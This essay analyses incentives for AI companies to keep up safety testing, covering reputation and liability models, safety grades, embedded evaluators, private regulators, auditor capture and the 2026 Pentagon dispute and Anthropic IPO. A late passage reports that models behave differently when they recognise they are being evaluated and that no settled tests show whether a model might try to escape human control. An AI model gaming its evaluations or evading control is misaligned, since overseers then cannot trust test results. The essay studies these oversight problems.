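Customers who lose trust in a company need an alternative to switch to, though we have so far assumed they can always leave. The two-developer game can show how much this matters.

In the version where the chance of discovery is 0.5, a company that cuts its tests expects to lose $200m through reputation and, as before, $50m through liability. Cutting still saves $50m and wins $150m of business from a rival that keeps testing. Now suppose that customers punish a careless company only if a safer one exists, whereas the earlier version assumed that they punish half as much when both are careless. Suppose also that a share k of the business the careless company loses goes to the safer rival, and the rest goes to nobody because those customers stop using AI or do the work themselves.

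| | B is safe | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 0, 0 | 200k − 150, −50 |
| **A cuts** | −50, 200k − 150 | 0, 0 |

*Payoffs in $m, with A's first.*

If both companies test fully, neither wants to change, because cutting testing alone would leave it $50m worse off. If both cut testing, customers punish neither, and the $50m each saves covers its expected liability. A company that then went back to full testing would lose $150m in the race and win back $200m × k from customers who had been waiting for a safer choice. If k is below 0.75, it would lose money overall, so neither company wants to change in this case either.

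The companies earn zero in both outcomes, so they have no reason to prefer either. The public does, because two companies that each add a 1% chance of $30bn in harm create $600m of expected harm and expect to pay for only $100m of it.

As before, the outcome depends on what each company expects of its rival. If k is 0.5, a company should stay safe when it thinks its rival will probably do the same, but if no customers move to the safer rival, the company has to be at least 75% sure. So anything that makes switching easier, such as software that works with several companies' models, helps the industry stay safe and may help it recover.

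Liability can penalize a careless company when customers can't, because a court will award damages even if the company's rival is just as bad. With k at 0.5, doubling the expected liability to $100m removes the gain from staying careless when the rival is careless, and any higher liability makes the careless outcome unstable. With k at zero, making that outcome unstable takes an expected liability of more than $200m.

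### Does competition strengthen reputation?

In *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, Chen and Hua (2017) found that whether competition makes a company more careful with its reputation depends on what makes the market competitive. In their model, companies sell products that suit some buyers better than others, and each decides how much to invest in safety.

Companies gain less from a good reputation when their products become more alike. According to Chen and Hua's 2015 draft, this is because similar products sell at lower prices. Companies then have less profit to lose, as in Klein and Leffler's market, and the law should make them pay for more of the harm. Chen and Hua don't recommend full liability, because customers who expect full compensation may be careless with the product.

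A good safety reputation is worth less when there are more competitors. But each company also sells less, so it may save less by cutting safety spending and be less tempted to do so. The best level of liability can therefore rise or fall as companies enter the market.

Easy switching can both strengthen and weaken the incentive for safety. If two AI models are nearly interchangeable, customers who leave a careless company will mostly go to its rival, which raises k. But the companies will also have thin margins, which lowers R. If R fell from $400m to $200m in the game above, a company that cut its tests while its rival didn't would come out $50m ahead, and cutting tests would be more profitable whatever the rival did, even with k at 1. Reputation encourages safety most when customers can switch easily but each one is worth a lot to the company that keeps them.

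Trout reports that when buyers can see how safe each product is, companies with similar products may compete so hard on safety that they spend more on it than is worthwhile for society. However, safety research is largely a fixed cost. A company that shares the market with many others spreads this cost over fewer sales, so more competition can reduce what it spends. For AI, the pessimistic results seem more relevant, because buyers see little of the safety work and much of that work is research.

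### When companies share a reputation

Buyers sometimes can't tell which company is to blame for a bad product. Klein and Leffler note that every company in the industry then loses some future sales, and the one that made the product bears only part of the loss. Baniak and Grajzl, in *Products Liability and Competition Policy when Firms Share a Collective Reputation*, study a market like this, where consumers know how often the industry's products cause harm but not how often any one company's do. A company that takes more care then improves its competitors' reputations as well as its own.

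Suppose an AI accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry and cost it $4bn in profit, shared equally among the companies. A company that raises the chance of an accident by one percentage point creates an expected loss of $40m. It bears $20m of that loss if there are two companies, but only $8m if there are five. Neither sum would deter a company that stands to gain $200m. Trout concludes from the research that reputation becomes a weaker incentive as the number of competitors grows, whether they share one reputation or each have their own.

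A brief episode of misconduct can also leave a group distrusted long after those responsible have gone. Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) models a group in which outsiders see each member's track record only imperfectly, and so judge the member partly by the group's past. Newcomers to a distrusted group gain little from behaving well, because people will not fully believe they are honest. Many therefore behave as badly as their predecessors did, which confirms the distrust.

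A disaster could weaken AI companies' incentive to be careful when the public most wants care. The remedy is to give outsiders a way to tell the companies apart. A careful company would then have its own reputation to protect, and a careless one could no longer pass most of its losses on to others.

### Pressure from business customers

Much of AI developers' revenue comes from other businesses, which have reputations of their own. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, models a market in which several competing companies use one provider's AI. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with a chatbot that might give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. Only the agencies are fined or lose reputation for such mistakes.

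1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can sell more trips, partly by taking sales from other agencies. Each agency therefore has reason to invest more in safety training than would maximize the agencies' combined profit. The size of the difference depends on how similar their services are and how many agencies there are. Suppose the services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety training halves the cost of mistakes. By Tsoy's formulas, two agencies then aim for 15% more safety training than would maximize their combined profit, and five aim for 53% more.

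A crowded industry isn't necessarily safer. With five agencies instead of two, each sells less, so each saves less by preventing mistakes and aims for a level of training about 17% lower.

The provider has a weaker incentive than the agencies because its safety training helps all of them at once, but it negotiates with each separately and collects only part of the benefit through its fees. With equal bargaining power between provider and agency, a flat subscription fee, and provider data whose value grows with the square root of its quantity, the provider collects about a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the industry's profit. The agencies make up the shortfall if they are still doing some training of their own, but this costs them more than it would have cost the provider.

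Making the provider liable doesn't necessarily help. If the law only moves part of the agencies' liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees by the same amount and nobody invests more in safety. Adding new liability does raise investment, unless most of it is for mistakes that training can't prevent. In that case it mainly makes the business less profitable, which reduces investment.

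Tsoy limits the model to everyday errors that become rarer with more training data, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The model also assumes that no agency can use AI to drive the others out of business. These assumptions fit a chatbot that gives bad advice about bookings, but not a race to build a system that could transform whole industries, where a business customer might accept more risk to be first. The model therefore supports relying on business customers for routine safety, but we can learn little from it about disasters.

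### Users who check, and the people they rely on

All these models depend on someone finding out what the companies are doing. Two papers use evolutionary game theory, in which people copy whoever is doing well, to study when users will get reliable information and act on it.

In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), Alalawi and colleagues model users who decide whether to trust AI, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to do their job properly. Regulators who gain nothing from good work stop doing it, and then safe development and trust disappear too. Governments can prevent this by rewarding regulators that catch unsafe developers, and some safe development then survives if the AI isn't too risky for users. Users can also prevent it by trusting AI only when regulators are effective, provided that regulation doesn't cost too much.

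Balabanova and colleagues, in *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), add journalists and other commentators, who can investigate developers or regulators and advise users on whether to trust them. Where there is no regulator, commentators can partly fill that role. But investigation is expensive, and commentators have to earn enough from good work to keep doing it.

As products become safer, users have less reason to pay for reviews that would expose the unsafe ones. Suppose that an unsafe product costs its user $100 and a reliable review costs $5 to read. If one product in ten is unsafe, the review saves the average reader $10 and is worth buying. Once fewer than one in twenty is unsafe, the review costs more than it saves, and users who think only of their own losses stop reading. Developers can then cut corners again with less fear of discovery. These users also have no reason to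 pay for investigations into dangers to other people, so someone else has to fund that work.

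## Who checks developers' safety, and who pays the checkers?

Most customers and investors cannot investigate an AI company themselves. In 2026 they can use grades based on public documents, records of accidents, and reports by outside researchers who work inside the companies. Some American lawmakers also want licensed private bodies to certify developers. These checkers differ in how much they can see and how much influence the company has over them.

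### Grades based on public evidence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer 2026 edition, it collected public evidence on nine companies and sent them a survey so they could add more. The evidence covered 37 indicators, such as test results and whistleblower policies. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then graded each company in six areas. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

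| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

*Overall grades from the Future of Life Institute. An F counts as 0 and an A+ as 4.3.*

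Four companies' overall grades fell in half a year and only Meta's rose. Grades also differed widely between areas. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. Six of the nine companies failed in that area.

A broken promise can have little effect on a developer's overall grade. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic still kept its C+ and its first place, and Meta moved up. A customer who looks only at the overall grade would not learn that either company had weakened or dropped its pledge.

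Companies can also improve some grades with paperwork. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and publishing a policy costs far less than a month of testing. The institute's reviewers tried to consider more than the documents. For example, they thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped a critic from speaking.

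*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored companies out of 100 only on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A company could score well on such an index while doing hardly any safety testing, as long as it disclosed that.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked 16 companies against the promises they made to the American government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was only a little over half. The companies averaged 17% on protecting their models from theft, and 11 of them scored zero. But Wang and colleagues could count only what companies had made public, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security, so some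 that scored zero may have protections they haven't disclosed.

Incident databases record harm that has already happened, so a skipped test won't appear in them if it hasn't yet led to harm. The best known is the AI Incident Database. Its editors work mostly from news stories, so a popular product will tend to have more entries than an obscure one that is just as dangerous.

### Evaluators inside the companies

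Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks also come from models that companies use internally long before selling them.

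In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outsiders "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

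| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team and time** | Six people | Six people for four months | A six-week pilot from early December |
| **Access** | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts |
| **What the company can redact** | Information in categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
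| **Other limits on publication** | Anthropic has no veto | Information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

*Main terms of three of the arrangements.*

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself decides whether something falls into one of the agreed categories. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

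Apollo and Transluce may also explain how redactions affected their conclusions. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's team can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before any serious conversation with others. This makes it harder to find problems that nobody had planned to look for.

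METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, as well as the systems that monitor the company's models. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work, though he welcomes it.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's September principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems. A delay makes sense when a report would show criminals how to exploit a flaw. But when developers are racing, a few weeks may be enough for a company to release the model before customers hear about the problem.

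The evaluators mostly don't depend on the companies' money. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for an assessment at Anthropic from August to October, although it used the company's AI for free. METR raised about $71m in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce is also unpaid for its work at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

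Independence requires more than separate funding. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

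METR has nevertheless contradicted Anthropic in public. Anthropic's August risk report covered the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

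Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. The assessment's terms let Anthropic redact anything non-public, which is broader than the categories it announced in October. As long as companies are racing, they will have a commercial reason to hide some of the facts that outsiders need to judge their safety.

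GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every three months. By that standard, the OpenAI pilots are too short. A company that knows when its assessors will leave can also postpone a risky decision until then.

### Licensed private regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to invite these evaluators. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a system that would take that choice away from developers. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who also co-wrote the study of cooperation with Askell, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which the system would regulate. It has four steps:

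1. A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a low rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences and must show that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
3. The government requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The regulators compete for business, while the government audits them and makes rules to protect their integrity.

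Hadfield and Clark argue that governments know too little about AI to write good technical rules, but that leaving the rules to industry bodies lets people whom voters cannot remove decide how much danger the public should accept. In the regulatory market they propose, elected governments make that decision and private regulators work out how to check that companies comply. For example, a private regulator that supervises banks might build software to sample their transactions automatically. They expect competition among regulators to produce more such inventions.

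Under American proposals, the government would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify AI developers against safety goals. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which developers opt in to earn customers' trust and clearer legal treatment. But a careless developer could stay out, and would lose little unless customers insisted on a certificate.

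*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) lists several attempts to write outside safety checks into law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. A California bill that offered protection from lawsuits in exchange for certification failed.

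### When does a private regulator stay vigilant?

A licensed regulator can save money by inspecting developers less thoroughly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how a government should pay regulators to prevent this. It adds private regulators, which choose to be high or low quality, to Han and colleagues' model of a race between SAFE and UNSAFE developers. A high-quality regulator pays for better tools and staff and catches an UNSAFE developer with probability d, while a low-quality regulator catches none. Developers see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how safe to be.

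The earlier example of a race can show how good a regulator has to be. Against one opponent of each type, a SAFE developer earned 50 + 0 per round and an UNSAFE one 60 + 30. Suppose now that a regulator stops any UNSAFE developer it catches. If a SAFE developer's rival is caught, the SAFE developer wins the whole prize, worth 100 a round. In Bova and colleagues' model the sums then become:

- **SAFE:** 50 + 100d
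- **UNSAFE:** 60(1 − d) + 30(1 − d²)

SAFE behaviour spreads once the probability of catching an offender, d, exceeds about 0.24. The threshold rises to about 0.38 if the regulator can only slow a lone offender to half the speed of a SAFE developer. A regulator can therefore deter most misconduct in this race while catching less than half of it.

High-quality checks are expensive, however. Suppose they cost the regulator 1 per developer and have a 50% chance of catching an UNSAFE one, which is enough to make developers SAFE. The government has 3 per developer to spend on rewards, and could pay these out in three ways.

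Under a **flat fee**, the regulator receives 3 whether or not it invests in quality. Investing would leave it with 2, so it doesn't invest.

Regulators could be paid a bounty for each UNSAFE developer they catch. While developers are UNSAFE, a good regulator expects to earn 1.5 in bounties after spending 1, a net gain of 0.5. But once developers notice that the regulator is good, they become SAFE. The regulator then catches nobody and loses 1, so it does better by staying bad and earning nothing.

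Under a vigilant incentive, the regulator gets a reward of 3 unless the government finds that it missed an UNSAFE developer. A good regulator keeps 2 because its developers are SAFE. A bad regulator has UNSAFE developers and loses its reward when the government finds out.

The timing of the reward explains the difference. Regulators receive a bounty only after catching a developer misbehaving, but a good regulator's main benefit comes earlier, when developers see it and decide not to misbehave. The vigilant incentive pays regulators for this deterrence.

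The government must still discover what the regulator missed. If it discovers a share m of these failures, a bad regulator expects to keep 3(1 − m), so high quality is more profitable only when m is above a third. Finding a third of the failures may be feasible for biased hiring software, which affects many people every week, but it is much harder for a safeguard against a rare disaster.

Bova and colleagues add that very generous rewards can lead to too much regulation when the technology is fairly safe. In their model, a regulatory market balances this danger against the risk of disaster better than direct government regulation does. But the model assigns each developer a regulator, so no developer can look for the most lenient one.

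### Who would hire a strict auditor?

Under current proposals, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, law professor Gabriel Weil explains in an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI. He criticizes letting developers choose. A verifier with a reputation for strictness could lose customers to one with a reputation for speed.

In the base case, skipping a month of tests is worth $200m to the developer before any penalties. If a strict auditor charged $2m and insisted on the tests, the developer could pay a lenient one $20m and still be far better off. Even without bribery, auditors who sincerely believed the tests were unnecessary would get more work.

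Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the financial crisis of 2008. Bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and an issuer that disliked one agency's opinion could go to another. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities built from risky home loans, and those securities later lost much of their value. Investors could see afterwards which bonds had failed, but a lenient AI auditor could approve unsafe practices for years without an accident exposing its mistakes.

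Supporters of private regulators reply that a licence changes the auditor's incentives. A rating agency had mainly its reputation to lose, but a government can close a licensed regulator that approves unsafe companies. Hadfield and Clark therefore want governments to audit the regulators against the required outcomes. This answers Weil's objection if the government is good at spotting failures, so the condition on m applies here too.

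Another remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment is strong evidence that the usual arrangement corrupts audits and that a government can fix it, although a pollution reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model.

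Charitable funding also avoids having developers pay their auditors. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits and was conceived by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, has philanthropic backers and has received gifts from employees of AI companies. Its other funders include Fathom and an AI insurance company, which both stand to gain if audits become common. A charity also cannot require a developer to give auditors access.

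Stein (2024) compared nine auditing systems in other industries and found that the best division between public and private auditors depends on the industry. Stein recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI. Weil prefers compulsory insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money.

### Can a checker make cutting corners unprofitable?

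If q, the chance that the skipped tests become known, rose from 0.2 to 0.5 in the base case, the total expected penalty would rise from $130m to $250m, which is more than the $200m the developer gains by skipping the tests.

Suppose leaks and journalists still expose one case in five. A checker would have to expose 37.5% of the other cases to raise q to 0.5, or about 22% to reach the break-even point of 0.375.

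An evaluator inside the company might manage this. If the evaluator sees half of the company's testing and notices 60% of the omissions there, 30% of the secret cases come out. That raises q to 0.44, and skipping the tests is no longer profitable. But if the company can keep half of those findings out of the public report, q is only 0.32, the total penalty is $178m, and skipping the tests is profitable again.

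The Future of Life Institute's reviewers are unlikely to achieve such a rise for secret omissions, because they rely on public documents and companies' own answers. Among current checkers, METR at Anthropic has the best chance, since it has broad access and can object publicly to redactions. Transluce could find a serious problem in a model that OpenAI uses only internally and be unable to publish it. None of these organizations has shown what share of deliberate omissions it would catch, so nobody can say with confidence that q has reached 0.375 at any company.

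Better access won't help if the tests are unreliable. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to pass. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI which found that models behave differently when they recognize they are being evaluated. A developer could therefore get a misleadingly good result without intending to deceive anyone.

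Voluntary checks also put the most open companies at a disadvantage. METR's finding about Anthropic's warning threshold became public because Anthropic had given METR access. If a rival gives no outsiders access, its q stays near 0.2, and it can skip the same tests with less risk to its reputation. Compulsory checks would remove the rival's advantage, provided it could not choose a more lenient checker.

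## Do customers, investors and staff punish unsafe conduct?

A checker that exposes skipped tests deters a developer only if somebody reacts. In the base case the reaction costs the developer $400m, but that figure is fictional, and there is little real evidence about AI companies. The clearest case so far is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February and March 2026. Anthropic lost a government contract because it kept limits on its technology. OpenAI took over the contract and lost some customers as a result.

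### The Pentagon dispute

Until shortly before its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was the only leading AI company with approval to work on classified military systems. It ruled out using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it allow "all lawful purposes" and threatened to end the contract and label the company a security risk if it refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

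*Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that on Friday 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200m.

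Many users were furious with OpenAI. A Reddit post urging people to cancel ChatGPT got 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. A few days later, Sensor Tower, which estimates app usage, published its figures in Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*.

| | Saturday 28 February, compared with the day before | Over a longer period |
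|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT uninstalls** | Up 295% | About three times the previous month's average over four days |
| **One-star reviews of ChatGPT** | Up 775% | Doubled again on Sunday |
| **ChatGPT's daily users** | Down 13% | Down 2% on the week before |
| **Claude downloads** | Up 51% | Overtook ChatGPT's on 2 March, for the first time |

*Sensor Tower's estimates for the United States, from Lee.*

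Claude also reached first place in Apple's US App Store that Saturday. On Monday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. So customers can embarrass a leading AI company within a weekend and draw a public response from its chief executive.

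### How much did OpenAI lose?

OpenAI's losses look much smaller when measured in users. Few people delete an app on a normal day, so uninstalls can quadruple without changing the total number of users much. ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily users in the United States than the previous week, and its worldwide total rose by 3% on the Monday. Its mobile audience was still about 60 times the size of Claude's. By mid-March, ChatGPT was back in first place in the App Store, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store*.

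OpenAI had just announced that it had more than 50 million subscribers. If 2% of them had cancelled a $20 monthly plan and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost about $240m in revenue, slightly more than the most it could earn from the Pentagon contract. A boycott of that size could make a company reconsider. But Sensor Tower's figures don't show how many paying customers left, and users who delete an app can reinstall it soon afterwards.

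Claude was also becoming more popular before the dispute. It ranked 124th in the App Store on 28 January. Anthropic then ran a Super Bowl advertisement mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and by 13 February Claude was in the top ten. ChatGPT's market share had been falling for longer. The research firm Apptopia estimated that its share of daily American users of AI apps fell from 69% to 45% in the year to January 2026, with much of the difference going to Google's Gemini. An analyst comparing ChatGPT's market share at the start and end of 2026 could easily blame the Pentagon deal for a decline that had already begun.

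It is also unclear what users were punishing. No system had failed or injured anyone, unlike in the attack on Hugging Face. Altman said his agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, much as Anthropic had demanded. Some people who left ChatGPT also cited a $25m donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group that supports Trump. Users may therefore have been reacting to the timing of the deal, or to party politics, as much as to the risks.

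Still, the boycott had some features that the models of reputation require. The news was simple and everybody heard it at once. Users also had an alternative they considered better, and Anthropic had recently released a feature that let them transfer their chatbot's memory of them to Claude. In the two-developer game, this raises k, the share of lost business that goes to the safer company. A skipped safety test would usually be harder to understand, and customers might not know whether any rival had done better.

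Surveys suggest that the public cares about AI safety in principle. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. But people can support rules that apply to every company and still choose the most capable chatbot. A better test of what customers will pay for safety would ask them to choose between products that differ in price, ability and safety record.

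### A customer that wanted fewer limits

The Pentagon, also a customer, punished Anthropic for keeping its safeguards. The supply-chain label threatened Anthropic's business beyond a single contract, because it could drive away other military contractors that worked with the company. Amodei had defended part of his refusal on safety grounds, arguing that AI was not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons.

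A buyer like this makes cutting corners more profitable. Suppose that in the base case a government offers a contract worth $50m in profit to a developer that drops a safeguard. The gain from cutting corners rises from $200m to $250m, and the chance of discovery needed to deter the developer rises from 0.375 to 0.5. A reputation for caution can even hurt a company if the buyer takes it as a sign that the company will be difficult to work with.

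Anthropic recovered from the Pentagon's punishment. About three months after the dispute, it overtook OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Its revenue was $4.8bn in the first quarter of 2026, and it expected $10.9bn in the second. The website Martin Cid attributes much of this growth to businesses and programmers using Claude to write and review code. Their demand may have had little to do with the dispute, so Anthropic's growth is weak evidence that the market rewarded its principles. It does show that a company with a strong product can survive losing a very large customer.

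On 27 August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Courts can therefore protect a company from a government that punishes it for its safety rules, although in this case the ruling took six months. Anthropic's IPO prospectus still warned investors that its positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny" and "disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies routinely include warnings about government policy, according to *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), so this one isn't proof that Anthropic expected trouble.

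### The charge against Anthropic

Anthropic weakened its main safety policy in February 2026 by dropping its pledge to pause unilaterally, in the same month that its stand against the Pentagon won it many new users. People who admired the company for refusing one customer's demands could easily have missed the policy change, which was in a long document and lacked the clear opponent and deadline of the Pentagon story.

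The change did lose Anthropic the goodwill of some specialists. On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories wrote that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using its safety brand to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges and racing to build AI that improves itself. The signatories included the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

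Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that the statement's signatories included both AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. This mix gave the statement publicity but makes its criticism harder to act on, because some signatories would be satisfied if Anthropic slowed down, while others would probably object. A company has little reason to change its conduct if no change would win back its critics.

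In response to critics, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company aims to create "a race to the top on safety". The company argues that commercial success lets it show others that careful development can be profitable. At the ceremony for its stock market debut, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure.

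Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow the development of its most advanced models unless the whole industry does. It would accept outside evaluators even if its competitors did not, but the rest of its plan depends on them. In the race models, this is sensible for a company that expects its rivals to keep going. Anthropic's reputation for safety has helped it recruit and sell, but has not been enough to make it slow down alone, which is the largest sacrifice safety would require.

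### What did investors do?

Anthropic priced its shares on the day the statement appeared. The price was higher than expected, and the company raised a record $81.3bn (Wheatley, 2026, *After Anthropic prices IPO higher than expected, shares shoot up 34%*). If the statement had frightened investors, the company might have had to accept a low price.

| Date | Anthropic's share price | What else happened |
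|---|---|---|
| **18 November** | Offered at $83 | Critics published their statement |
| **19 November** | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | The Nasdaq index fell 2.3% |
| **20 November** | Fell 8.5% | Investors sold AI shares in general |
| **24 November** | Fell to $76 | No clear cause |

*Anthropic's first days on the stock market.*

The first day's prices come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) links the next day's fall to the wider retreat from AI shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) gives no clear reason for the fall on 24 November. Some investors may have sold because of the criticism, but these prices provide no evidence that they did.

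The prices don't prove that investors ignored safety either. Anthropic had no public share price before 19 November, so nobody can compare its value just before the statement with its value just after. Investors had also known about the weakened policy for nine months and could already have allowed for it in the price they offered.

Investors may want the conduct that critics condemn. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus presents self-improving AI as the core of its business plan and says the company will lose to its rivals without it. An investor who accepts this may take an accusation that Anthropic is racing to build such AI as evidence that the plan is on track.

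Investors have a reason to worry about accidents. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes lists how a failure could cost them money: lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and a loss of trust among business customers. Several of these costs come from courts and regulators, so investors will press harder for safety where the law is strict. Anthropic also warned investors that its business depends in part on Amodei's reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

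The same investors might punish a company for being careful. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that the share price will react if the company makes safety decisions that are bad for profits. Investors can measure what a delay costs immediately, but the accident it prevents never appears in the accounts.

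### Staff who leave and staff who own shares

Employees are better placed than customers to punish unsafe conduct. They know which tests the company skipped, and the company can't easily replace its best researchers. When they leave, they can take their skills to a rival and tell the public why.

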